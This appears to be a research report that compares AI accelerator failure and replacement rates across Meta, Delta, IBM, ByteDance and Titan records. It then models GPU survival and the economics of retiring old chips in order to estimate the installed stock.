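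Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analyzed 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and the other with about 8,000. The records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. For jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs, as the formula predicts. Kokolis and colleagues projected 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours (about 14 minutes) for one on 131,072.

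These projections follow from the larger cluster's rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, with eight GPUs to a server. That rate does not match the mean time to failure of 7.9 hours that Kokolis and colleagues give in the same study for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, the 128 servers needed for such a job would run for about 29 hours between failures. A mean of 7.9 hours would suit a job almost four times as large. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper on recovering from chip failures, repeats the 7.9-hour figure.

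Estimates of the time between interruptions on clusters of 100,000 GPUs also differ. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 18 minutes, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate of about 30 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues also report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a smaller Meta cluster. At that rate, training on 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight would be interrupted every 50 minutes. An interval of 18 minutes would require 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, nearly the same rate as on the older A100 research cluster. Either Meta's servers failed much more often in the largest cluster, or the 18-minute figure comes from other data. An estimator who calculates a failure rate per chip from a cluster's interval could be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

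### What other operators have counted

The larger of Meta's two research clusters had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days, and the smaller had 2.34. Kokolis and colleagues counted jobs on more than 128 GPUs that ended because a server stopped responding, or that failed within minutes of a critical hardware warning. The rates equal 2.37 and 0.85 failures per server per year, or about 30 and 11 per 100 GPU-years with eight GPUs per server. These figures include failures of network links, file systems and all other infrastructure, so the comparable Llama 3 figure is the total of 17 rather than the 11 for GPUs.

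Meta's later training was interrupted less often. Salpekar and colleagues found 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring training job on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had 3.8 by the same measure. If each server held eight GPUs, the later rate comes to between 10 and 11 interruptions per 100 GPU-years from all causes.

Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions by cause. GPU memory, GPU processors, overheating parts and corrupted results account for 251 of them, or about 4 per 100 GPU-years. Another 122 involved devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs and drives to the rest of the server. Some of these devices were GPUs, and others were solid-state drives with a firmware bug. Even if all 122 interruptions had involved GPUs, the GPU rate would be just under 6 per 100 GPU-years, about half the rate in the Llama 3 run.

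The Delta system at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is much smaller, but its records cover both errors and replacements for the same GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors (13.5 per GPU per year), and the H100s had 1,821 (7.5 per GPU per year).

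Most of these errors came from the unit that translates memory addresses, and a bug in a user's program can trigger that kind of error. Without the address-translation errors, the rate drops to 5.4 a year for an A100 and 0.35 for an H100. The remaining A100 errors were mostly in a small control processor and in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. The H100s had only three control-processor errors and no NVLink errors.

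Memory errors, by contrast, were more frequent on the H100s. The A100s had 34 memory errors that the hardware could not correct, and the H100s had 24 in a much shorter time. The mean time between such errors was 283,271 hours (about 32 years) for an A100 and 88,768 hours (about ten years) for an H100. Most of the gap comes from the H100s' larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes per chip, compared with 40 on these A100s. Per gigabyte, the H100's interval is only about a quarter shorter.

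Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s during the study, or 0.4 replacements per 100 GPU-years for the A100s and 0.8 for the H100s. Only two H100 replacements are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year, so these data can't show which generation lasts longer.

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports server crashes on Vela, an IBM cluster with thousands of A100s, eight to a server. Over two years, about 2 percent of the servers crashed in an average month, and 5 percent in the worst month. The average is equivalent to about 24 crashes per 100 servers a year, or 3 per 100 GPUs. The main cause was the board that holds the GPUs, though faults in the connections between GPUs and in the server's own memory also contributed. The rate looks low compared with Meta's partly because IBM separately counts faults that don't crash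 the server, which is often the case when a single GPU fails or a memory cell is corrupted.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has published incident counts from its whole training platform. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs. Errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, made up 36 percent of incidents, and explicit GPU memory errors made up 0.3 percent. *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces an earlier classification of faults in ByteDance clusters, in which GPU memory errors make up 38.9 percent. Wan and colleagues' list includes full disks, overloaded processors and engineers' own code changes, which lowers the share of each type of hardware fault.

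Eviction rates can be calculated for two ByteDance training runs on 9,600 Hopper GPUs. An eviction is the removal of one or more servers from the job, whether or not a later test found a fault. In a three-month run, the operators evicted machines and restarted the job 143 times, or about 6 times per 100 GPU-years. In a one-month run, they did this 80 times, or 10 times per 100 GPU-years.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes software that diagnoses faulty machines, including those with Google's TPUs, in more than 50 clusters. The software reduced downtime by 16.1 percent on TPU machines and 18.3 percent on GPU machines. A failure rate can't be calculated from these percentages, but the paper's description of the repair process helps to interpret one. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and a fault in any of them takes the whole machine offline. Many faults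 disappear when a technician unplugs a component and plugs it back in. A count of failed TPU machines would therefore greatly overstate the number of broken TPUs.

The next table puts the rates on one scale. Where an operator reported failures per server, the last column divides them by eight.

| Cluster and chips | Period | Event counted | Events per 100 chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | Critical errors in the logs | 1,350 |
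| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | Critical errors in the logs | 750 |
| Meta research, about 16,000 A100s | 11 months | Failures of large jobs, any infrastructure cause | 30 |
| Meta research, about 8,000 A100s | 11 months | Failures of large jobs, any infrastructure cause | 11 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruptions, any cause | 17 |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruptions, GPU causes | 11 |
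| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | About ten weeks (implied) | Unexpected interruptions, any cause | 11 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | About ten weeks (implied) | Unexpected interruptions, GPU causes | 4 to 6 |
| ByteDance, 9,600 Hopper GPUs | Three months | Evictions followed by a restart | 6 |
| ByteDance, 9,600 Hopper GPUs | One month | Evictions followed by a restart | 10 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | Uncorrectable memory errors | 10 |
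| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | Uncorrectable memory errors | 3 |
| IBM Vela, thousands of A100s | Two years | Server crashes | 3 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | GPUs replaced | 0.8 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | GPUs replaced | 0.4 |

### Why the rates differ

The 448 A100s on Delta appear in the table at both 1,350 and 0.4, so the rate for a single group of chips can vary more than three-thousandfold depending on which events are counted. Most logged errors never threaten the chip. An NVLink error on Delta led to a failed job only about half the time, because many programs were not using the link. According to Li and colleagues, Huawei's software grades faults in its Ascend chips on six levels. A fault at the lowest level needs no action, and one at the highest leads the system to isolate the chip. A fleet could have thousands of lowest-level faults for each one at the highest level.

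One fault can also leave several records. On Meta's larger research cluster, 43 percent of PCIe errors coincided with a report that a GPU had dropped off the bus. Cui and colleagues merged identical messages from the same GPU if they came within five seconds of each other, but they still counted an uncorrectable memory error and the resulting attempt to swap in a spare row of memory as two events.

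Repair tickets are another kind of count, somewhere between errors and replacements. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,550 tickets on one AI platform over four years. Converting this count to a rate requires dividing it by the number of machines and the time they ran.

Evictions also overstate faults because ByteDance's system removes a whole group of eight servers when it can't quickly tell which one is causing a problem, though usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept removing six or seven healthy servers each time because searching for the exact fault would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In the three-month run, 15 of the 143 evictions relied on this group analysis. Those 15 could have removed 120 servers, nearly as many as the other 128 evictions would have removed at one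 server each.

#### Chips and servers

How to convert server failures into a rate per chip depends on what is being estimated. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, each server stops a job 0.84 times a year. When the operator takes that server out for testing, all eight of its GPUs go with it, so each GPU also loses working time 0.84 times a year. An estimate of available capacity needs this rate. Usually no more than one of the eight GPUs is faulty, and often none is. If each incident involves at most one faulty GPU, dividing by eight gives a ceiling of about 0.1 faults per GPU a year, and an estimate of broken chips should start from that ceiling.

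The studies also count operating time differently. Kokolis and colleagues divided failures by the days that servers spent running jobs. The Delta figures use every hour in the study period, although average GPU utilization was 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. If errors occur only under load, Delta's rates per hour of work would be about twice the published rates.

#### New hardware and better detection

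A 54-day snapshot may cover an unusual period. On the larger of Meta's research clusters, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, until engineers fixed it. In spring 2024 the operators added a check on connections to the file system, and the recorded failure rate rose because the check detected problems that had probably existed before.

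New hardware often fails more when it is first deployed. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta introduced AMD's MI350X accelerator into a fleet that had contained only Nvidia GPUs. The rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak as engineers resolved memory faults and silent data corruption. Meta also checks new servers for corrupted results before they join the training pool, and this check catches more than twice as many faulty machines as the manufacturer's own tool. Such screening lowers the later failure rate without making individual chips more durable.

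The two Meta training runs suggest that operators can remove much of an early failure rate. Faulty GPU processors caused about 6 interruptions per 100 GPU-years in the Llama 3 run and fewer than 1 in the later one. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to fixes for specific faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Interruptions from memory faults fell much less, from 3.0 to 2.4 per 100 GPU-years. The comparison is rough because the fault categories may not match exactly, and some GPU faults may have been counted under PCIe in the later run. Even so, it is a good reason not to apply the Llama 3 rate to every year of a chip's life.

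Failure rates do not always fall over time. Wan and colleagues saw more failures and slowdowns late in their long training runs. They attribute some of these to new code and the rest to prolonged training, which they say had made the cluster more vulnerable. A few months of data from one cluster are weak evidence of wear, but a constant failure rate is also an assumption.

#### A few bad servers

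Failures are concentrated on particular machines. Kokolis and colleagues searched for "lemon" servers, which kept causing failures although they passed the routine checks. They found 24 in the larger cluster, about 1.2 percent of its servers, and 16 in the smaller one. After the operators dealt with these servers, the share of jobs on 512 or more GPUs that failed dropped from 14 to 4 percent. GPUs were the root cause in 28 percent of the lemon servers, and the rest had other problems, such as bad memory modules or faulty PCIe connections.

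On Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, all 37 interruptions from corrupted results came from seven servers out of roughly 4,000. At Delta, leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error nearly tripled the mean time between errors. The average MTBF therefore understates the reliability of a typical chip. Replacing the seven bad servers would resolve all 37 logged failures, and subtracting 37 GPUs from the installed stock, let alone 37 servers, would remove too much.

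#### Load and heat

Meta's two research clusters used the same type of server, but the larger one had almost three times the failure rate, and its GPUs were replaced about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the larger cluster's workloads, which included training large language models, strained the GPUs more than the computer vision research on the smaller one. Delta's engineers noticed that errors in the A100's control processor tended to appear during heavy machine-learning benchmarks. Both observations are consistent with chips failing sooner under heavier use, but neither comes from an experiment that varied only the load.

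There is less evidence on how heat affects failure rates, so an estimator has little basis for adjusting a rate for a hot data center. During the Llama 3 run, higher midday temperatures changed training speed by 1 to 2 percent, and only six interruptions were traced to a thermal interface or sensor. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that the H100's larger number of memory stacks makes heat harder to remove, which might contribute to its memory errors.

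#### Newer systems

None of the rates in the table covers Google's TPUs or Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The older figures may not apply to newer chips, since in Delta's records the H100 did far better than the A100 on NVLink and far worse on memory. Nvidia's GB200 system joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, and Kokolis and colleagues expected it to move the unit of repair from the server to the rack. If operators start to report rack outages, dividing by eight will no longer give a rate per chip.

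## From failures to permanent losses

The operators of Delta, the Illinois system, logged more than 16,000 critical errors on their A100s and H100s and replaced six GPUs. An estimate of the installed stock should subtract at most those six, because even a replaced GPU can be repaired and used in another server.

How often a failure becomes a permanent loss depends on what operators, vendors and repairers do with the faulty chip. Some of the fullest records come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per server. Titan ran scientific simulations from 2012 until Oak Ridge shut it down in 2019, so its records cover individual GPUs up to ages that few of today's accelerators have reached.

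### What happens to a failed GPU

Many of Titan's failures began with a double-bit error, in which two bits in the same piece of stored data flip. The GPU's error-correcting hardware can fix one flipped bit but can only detect two, so it stops the program before wrong results spread. As Tiwari, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Reliability Lessons Learned From GPU Experience With The Titan Supercomputer*, a cosmic ray or a voltage fluctuation can cause such an error in a GPU that is not defective. The user then restarts the job, and the installed stock does not change.

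If part of a card's memory is faulty, the driver software can record that part's address and stop using it. This "page retirement" removes a tiny amount of memory but prolongs the card's life, so the card remains in the installed stock.

If the errors continue, the operator drains the server, giving it no new jobs and taking it offline for testing. The GPU is out of use, but it still belongs in the installed stock because it may return within days. Only an estimate of the capacity available that day should exclude it.

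In Titan's early years, Oak Ridge pulled any card that had a double-bit error, stress-tested it in a separate cluster, and returned it to the vendor only after it had shown a set number of errors. The rule seems to have loosened later, since *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* describes operators who waited for several errors before they removed a GPU. A technician then swapped the faulty part, and the server went back into service.

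Some GPU failures come from the way the machine was assembled. In 2013 the Titan supercomputer had frequent "off-the-bus" errors, in which a server loses contact with its GPU. Engineers traced the errors to the way the cards were attached, and the errors almost disappeared after they soldered the connections. insideHPC's *Titan Supercomputer Users Enjoy Increased Stability* (2014) describes two rounds of repairs after delivery, the second of which took about 20 percent of the machine offline at a time. The repairs put GPUs out of use temporarily but did not reduce the installed stock.

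A failed card leaves the installed stock when someone decides it isn't worth repairing, even if its processor still works. When Titan's GPUs began to fail in large numbers in 2015, the cause was a manufacturing fault on the card rather than in the GPU chip. The faulty component was hard to repair, so Oak Ridge replaced whole modules, and many working processors presumably left service with them.

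Some owners may therefore repair a fault that others would treat as a permanent loss. A $25,000 GPU justifies more hours of repair work than a $2,000 one. An owner in China who can't send a restricted Nvidia GPU back to the manufacturer, or easily buy another, also has more reason to pay a local workshop to fix it. Applying an American replacement rate to Chinese chips might overstate China's losses.

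### How many failures end in replacement

Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, while the A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors and the H100s had 24. Even if memory errors had caused every replacement, only about one in eight of the A100 errors and one in twelve of the H100 errors would have led to one.

If one in ten GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run had also led to a replacement, the 11 percent failure rate would correspond to a replacement rate of about 1 percent a year, close to Delta's 0.4 and 0.8 percent. But the one-in-ten ratio comes from six replaced GPUs and could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

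*GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned page of research notes, gives a much higher figure for newer chips. It attributes to the chip analyst Dylan Patel the claim that 15 percent of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer, and it describes these as early failures that screening can catch. The claim is second-hand, and a returned GPU is not necessarily lost, because the manufacturer may repair it. Even if the figure is roughly right, applying it every year would seriously overstate losses, because these failures happen in a chip's first months.

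A vendor's warranty expenses would not show how many chips were scrapped either, because they combine the cost of repairs and replacements.

### How replacements change the count

Suppose a vendor has sold 1,000 GPUs and one of them fails for good. The effect on the count depends on where the replacement comes from:

| What the operator does next | Sales implied by the vendor's revenue | Working GPUs |
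|---|---|---|
| Leaves the slot empty | 1,000 | 999 |
| Installs a spare that was among the 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Buys another GPU | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| Gets a new GPU free under warranty | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Replacing a lost GPU with a spare fills the data center again, but the stock is still one GPU smaller because it already included the spare on the shelf.

Revenue-based estimates of working GPUs already account for free warranty replacements. If a vendor sells 1,000 GPUs and replaces one for free after it fails, it has shipped 1,001 GPUs and been paid for 1,000, which is also the number still working. Subtracting the failure from the revenue-based count would give 999, one too few. Estimates based on revenue, like Epoch AI's for Nvidia, should therefore subtract only the losses that the vendor did not replace for free. An estimate based on unit shipments includes the free replacement,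 so it has to subtract the failed GPU as well.

Refurbished GPUs create the opposite risk. A shipment total may count the same GPU twice if a vendor repairs a returned GPU and ships it to another customer. A list of data centers can also count a GPU twice if it keeps the GPU in its first owner's total after it has moved. Epoch AI considered double counting of second-hand GPUs in an earlier estimate of Nvidia's installed capacity, which it found to be growing 2.3-fold a year. If owners keep GPUs for three years before selling them, double-counted GPUs should make up less than a twelfth of the total, because capacity grows about 12-fold in that time (2.3³ ≈ 12).

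Titan is an extreme case. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, describe records of more than 30,000 GPUs from Titan, although it could hold only 18,688 at a time. Counting every GPU that ever worked in Titan, without subtracting those removed, would overstate the number in service by at least 60 percent.

### Titan's wave of failures

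For its first two and a half years, Titan had about one GPU failure a week, far fewer than the one a day its planners had projected. One a week among 18,688 GPUs is an annualized rate of 0.28 percent.

Failures began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors stopped 58 jobs in 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. At the peak, when its GPUs were about three and a half years old, Titan was losing 12 servers a day, equivalent to 23 percent of its GPUs a year. That is more than eighty times the earlier rate, although the two rates don't count exactly the same events.

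Oak Ridge decided to replace GPUs before they failed. Nvidia no longer made the K20X and had not planned spare parts for so many failures, so at first there were too few replacements. By July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs, roughly half of the machine's total, with units that had been found or newly manufactured. Nvidia used a model based on age, location and exposure to heat to choose which GPUs to replace. At the height of the problem, the model was over 90 percent accurate in predicting which GPUs would fail.

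Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analyzed the whole history of Titan's GPUs. They count three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly of the GPUs and one on the circuit boards, and their data cover more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. (The description of their published data files gives 100,000 hours, which Titan's GPUs together would have reached in under six hours.) The files contain one record per GPU, identified by serial number, with its location, time in service and errors.

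#### Kaplan-Meier curves

Most of Titan's GPUs did not fail while under observation. Oak Ridge removed some in working order, and others were still running when it shut the machine down. Statisticians call such a record censored, meaning that we know the GPU lasted at least, say, five years, but not how much longer it would have lasted.

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates a survival function from records like these by counting each GPU only while it was under observation. Suppose an operator installs ten GPUs. One fails at age two, the operator removes four working GPUs at age three, and one of the remaining five fails at age four. Nine of ten GPUs survived past age two, and four of the five still under observation survived past age four, so the estimated share surviving past age four is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72 percent. Counting two failures among all ten GPUs would give 80 percent, which is too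 high because it assumes that none of the four removed GPUs would have failed by age four. Dropping those four from the data would give 67 percent, which is too low.

The calculation assumes that the removed GPUs would have lasted about as long as the ones that stayed. That is doubtful for Titan, because Oak Ridge removed the GPUs that Nvidia expected to fail soonest. The remaining GPUs were probably more reliable, so a single curve for the whole machine would overstate survival. Separate curves for GPUs in similar positions reduce this bias, since position was one of the main inputs to Nvidia's model.

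#### Cox regression and the effect of heat

Titan's GPUs sat in 200 cabinets, each with three stacked cages. Cold air entered at the bottom. Tiwari and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than those in the bottom one.

Cox regression measures how much such a difference matters. It assumes that each GPU's hazard at age a is a common baseline, h₀(a), multiplied by a factor for its circumstances:

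h(a) = h₀(a) × e^(βx)

If x is 1 for GPUs in the top cage and 0 for those in the bottom cage, e^β is the hazard ratio between them. A hazard ratio of 3 would mean that, at any age, a surviving GPU in the top cage was three times as likely to fail in the next month as one in the bottom cage. The method doesn't assume that the baseline rises or falls with age, but it does assume that the ratio is the same at every age.

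Ostrouchov and colleagues concluded that reliability depended heavily on how well heat could escape, and that it varied with fine details of the cooling system and job scheduling. Scheduling determined where heat was generated. Titan's software filled servers from the front of a fixed list, so those at the front worked the most hours. According to reading notes on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, hazard ratios were higher in the top cage and in the part of the network that received more work.

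The survival curves differed widely by position. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, uses the curves for the bottom cage, where cooling was best and more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. Six-year survival in that cage ranged from just over 60 percent in the worst positions to above 90 percent in the best.

### Two ways to fail

A GPU that is lost to a double-bit error can't later be lost to an off-the-bus failure, so we never observe when the second failure would have happened. Statisticians call these competing risks. The usual solution is to treat a failure of one type as censoring for the other, which means recording only that the other type had not happened by then.

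Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, applied this to the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 with off-the-bus errors. The other 15,099, or 78 percent, are censored. The researchers excluded later replacements because few had failed and those failures seemed to have a different cause.

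There were 4,220 recorded failures and about 9,500 replacements by mid-2017, so more than half of the replaced GPUs had probably never failed in either way. Some may have had other faults that are not in the published data. Still, counting every replacement as a failure would more than double the failure rate.

Min and colleagues fitted Weibull curves, which Dutch statisticians use for machinery. For off-the-bus failures, the shape parameter was about 5, so the hazard rises with the fourth power of age. A six-year-old GPU would be 16 times as likely to fail this way in a given month as a three-year-old one. Double-bit errors required a mixture of two curves. Around 60 percent of GPUs followed a curve even steeper than the one for off-the-bus failures, while the rest had such a low hazard that they would hardly ever have a double-bit error. Min and colleagues suspect two separate causes, but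 the pattern would also fit a defect in only some of the boards.

Heat shortened GPU lives considerably. In the fitted model, a GPU in the bottom cage lasted nearly twice as long before an off-the-bus failure as one in the top cage. GPUs in cabinets near a wall did worse than those in cabinets near open space. Position within a cage also mattered, but accounts differ on which positions were worse. Min and colleagues place the shorter-lived GPUs lower in the cage and suggest temperature as the reason, although lower positions should be cooler. Clark and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, place those GPUs higher up, which is consistent with the temperature explanation.

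Combining the fitted curves for both types of failure gives the percentage of GPUs still working at each age, for an average cabinet:

| Position | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom cage, best position | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Bottom cage, worst position | 100 | 96 | 60 |
| Top cage, best position | 100 | 73 | 23 |
| Top cage, worst position | 98 | 31 | 3 |

The six-year figures for the bottom cage agree with Goedecke's reading of the original curves. Those for the top cage are less certain, because Oak Ridge replaced many of the GPUs there before they reached that age. After two years, survival rates in the best and worst positions on Titan were almost the same. An operator could not have predicted from those rates that most GPUs in the best positions would last past year six, while most in the worst would be gone by year four.

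### The 2.9-year figure

A widely used figure for the mean time between failures, 2.9 years per GPU, also comes from Titan. Epoch AI cites Ostrouchov and colleagues for it and lists it alongside the nine years from the Llama 3 run, but doesn't say which GPUs or events the 2.9 years covers.

The 2.9-year figure can't be the average time to a first failure across Titan's whole life. At one failure for every 2.9 GPU-years, 100,000 GPU-years would contain about 34,000 failures. Min and colleagues count 4,220 among the older GPUs and only a few among the newer ones, which is more than 20 GPU-years per failure. Even at the peak, when Titan was losing 12 servers a day, the MTBF per GPU across all 18,688 was 4.3 years.

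The figure could come from a smaller group of GPUs or from counting repeated errors on the same GPU. It could also be the average age of the GPUs that had failed. This is plausible because off-the-bus failures were most common at around three and a half years, but little could then be inferred from the figure about the 78 percent that had not failed. Without knowing which explanation is right, an estimator should not use 2.9 years as the service life of a GPU.

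Epoch AI treats both numbers as lower bounds on lifespan because many failures are not permanent. This is a reasonable allowance for repairs, but it ignores the age of the chips. In Titan's early years, one GPU failure a week across the system meant an MTBF of 358 years per GPU, which is clearly not a lower bound on the lifespan of a K20X.

### Most AI chips are still young

Today's accelerators are in much the same position as Titan's GPUs in 2014. If sales grow steadily by a factor of G each year and no chips retire, the number of chips of age a is proportional to G^(−a), and the average age is

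1 / ln G

With sales growing 3.3-fold a year, the average age of the stock is 0.84 years, or about ten months. Only 9 percent of the stock would be more than two years old, and less than 3 percent more than three. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the average age would be 13 months. These ages are weighted by computing capacity. The average age per chip is somewhat higher, because older chips are less powerful and so make up a larger share of units than of capacity.

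Nearly every accelerator in the world is therefore a censored observation. At the end of 2026, the oldest H100s have been in service for about four years and the oldest Blackwell chips for about two. A Kaplan-Meier curve for the H100 has to stop at age four because no H100 has been in service longer. Data on millions of H100s can give a very precise estimate of the hazard in the first year of service, but no information about the hazard in the eighth.

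Data on A100s go back further, to 2020, but the A100 is a different design, and in Delta's records the two generations had quite different weaknesses.

### Extending a failure rate to year eight

Analysts often assume that the failure rate seen so far will continue. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a calculation based on the Llama 3 run in which GPUs and their memory fail at 9 percent a year, so about 27 percent fail in three years. The same arithmetic gives 72 percent after eight years and more than 100 percent after twelve, which is impossible.

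Adding up the annual failure rate overstates the losses. If 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, 25 percent are gone after three years and 53 percent after eight. A bigger problem is that the 9 percent counts interruptions, most of which probably did no lasting damage. Even with a correct rate of permanent loss, compounding is accurate only if an eight-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one.

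That assumption would have failed badly on Titan. Extending the 2014 failure rate to year eight would have given an estimated loss of about 2 percent of the GPUs. Titan closed before it reached its eighth year, and by then 22 percent of the older GPUs had recorded failures. The share would surely have been higher if Oak Ridge had not replaced so many in advance. Extending the peak rate of 2016 would have been just as misleading in the other direction, giving a loss of about 85 percent after eight years, when most of the GPUs in the bottom cage were still working at six.

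Engineers often expect failure rates to follow a "bathtub" curve, which starts high while defective units drop out, stays low for some years and climbs as parts wear out. Titan's double-bit errors had no early peak, which Tiwari and colleagues credit partly to strict testing before the machine entered service. Meta's falling interruption rates suggest that current AI clusters do have early problems that operators later fix. A rate measured in a new cluster may therefore be too high for years two to four and too low for year eight.

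Titan's failures came from one faulty component on one model of card, the K20X, and heat made them worse, so they don't show that accelerators in general wear out at three and a half years. The H100 doesn't use that board, but its stacked memory and much higher power draw could each cause other problems as it ages. Operators' observations so far are compatible with anything from a nearly flat hazard rate to a steep rise after year five.

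The size of the world's fleet does little to reduce the risk of such surprises. If chips failed independently, random variation would average out across 20 million of them. But a manufacturing fault affects many chips of the same model at about the same age, and a few Nvidia models make up most of the world's AI computing capacity.

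## Service lives: when owners retire chips that still work

Delta's operators replaced fewer than 1 percent of their GPUs a year. At that rate, about 95 percent of a cohort would still work after six years, and the installed stock would depend mainly on when owners switch off working chips. That decision depends largely on whether the owner has spare electricity.

### When power is plentiful

An owner with free rack space and a large enough grid connection can add new chips without removing old ones. An old chip then only has to cover its own running costs:

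keep running while revenue > electricity + upkeep

The purchase price isn't part of this rule because switching the chip off doesn't recover it, though a good offer could still persuade the owner to sell the chip.

It takes little revenue to cover the electricity for an A100. The chip draws up to 400 watts, and less than half of an AI data center's power reaches the chips, so 800 watts is a fair allowance for the chip and everything around it. At an assumed electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 6.4 cents an hour, or about $560 a year, which is 4 to 6 percent of the $10,000 to $15,000 that an A100 cost in 2022. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and, on the same assumptions, uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour.

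Upkeep is harder to price because some of it, such as stocking spare parts and maintaining old drivers, costs nearly as much for a thousand machines as for ten thousand. An owner may therefore retire a whole product line once few of its machines remain, even though each remaining chip still earns more than its electricity costs.

### When power is scarce

If a site already uses all the electricity it can get, every new chip displaces an old one. Replacement then pays when

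(new chip's earnings per kilowatt − old chip's earnings per kilowatt) × new chip's service life > new chip's cost per kilowatt

Earnings here means yearly revenue after upkeep. The price of electricity drops out, because the site uses the same amount either way.

The B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so its price is also its cost per kilowatt. The H100 cost about $34,000 at release. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that release prices doubled roughly every five years, which would put the B200 at around $45,000. A price of $40,000 spread over five years of service comes to $8,000 a year.

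One kilowatt runs two and a half A100s or one B200. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt, so it matches 7.5 A100s, and replacing the A100s with it adds the output of five more. If a unit of computation earns the same on either chip, that extra output must bring in $8,000 a year to justify the swap. That is $1,600 per A100, or 18 cents an hour. The threshold for the H100 is much higher, because one kilowatt of H100s already does about 60 percent of a B200's work.

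| Chip in place | Worth running if it earns more than | Worth replacing with a B200 if it earns more than | The same, if the B200 lasts only three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.06 an hour | $0.18 an hour | $0.30 an hour |
| H100 | $0.11 an hour | $0.97 an hour | $1.62 an hour |

The first threshold applies where power is plentiful, and the other two apply where it is scarce. Interest, new servers and lost output during the swap would raise the replacement thresholds, while money from selling the old chips would lower them.

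High earnings are a reason to keep an old chip running where power is plentiful, but to replace it where power is scarce, because a new chip could earn much more from each kilowatt. An owner who expects new chips to last only three years should keep the old ones longer.

Owners would replace chips sooner if the performance gap were larger. Kshirsagar (2025) writes in *Lifespan of AI Chips* that Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as an H100. A GB200 module contains two GPUs, so each would be 2 to 2.5 times as fast, close to the 2.4 times used in the table. If a single 1,000-watt GPU were four to five times as fast, an H100 would be worth replacing once its earnings fell to about 30 cents an hour.

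The speed of progress also affects when owners retire chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and power consumption every 15 years, which implies that performance per watt doubled about every 1.6 years. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of late 2024, performance per watt tripled, a slower pace equivalent to doubling about every 2.8 years. Nvidia has released new models more often, but on this measure the A100 has become outdated more slowly than the long-run trend would have suggested.

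Even an owner who is short of power may keep old chips because new ones are hard to get. An owner who receives a limited number of B200s will put them in a new building first, where they don't replace older chips. Old buildings may also lack the power and cooling that each rack of new chips needs. In a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, Jeetu Patel of Cisco said he expected companies to have to re-rack their existing data centers with far more power per rack.

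### What owners have done so far

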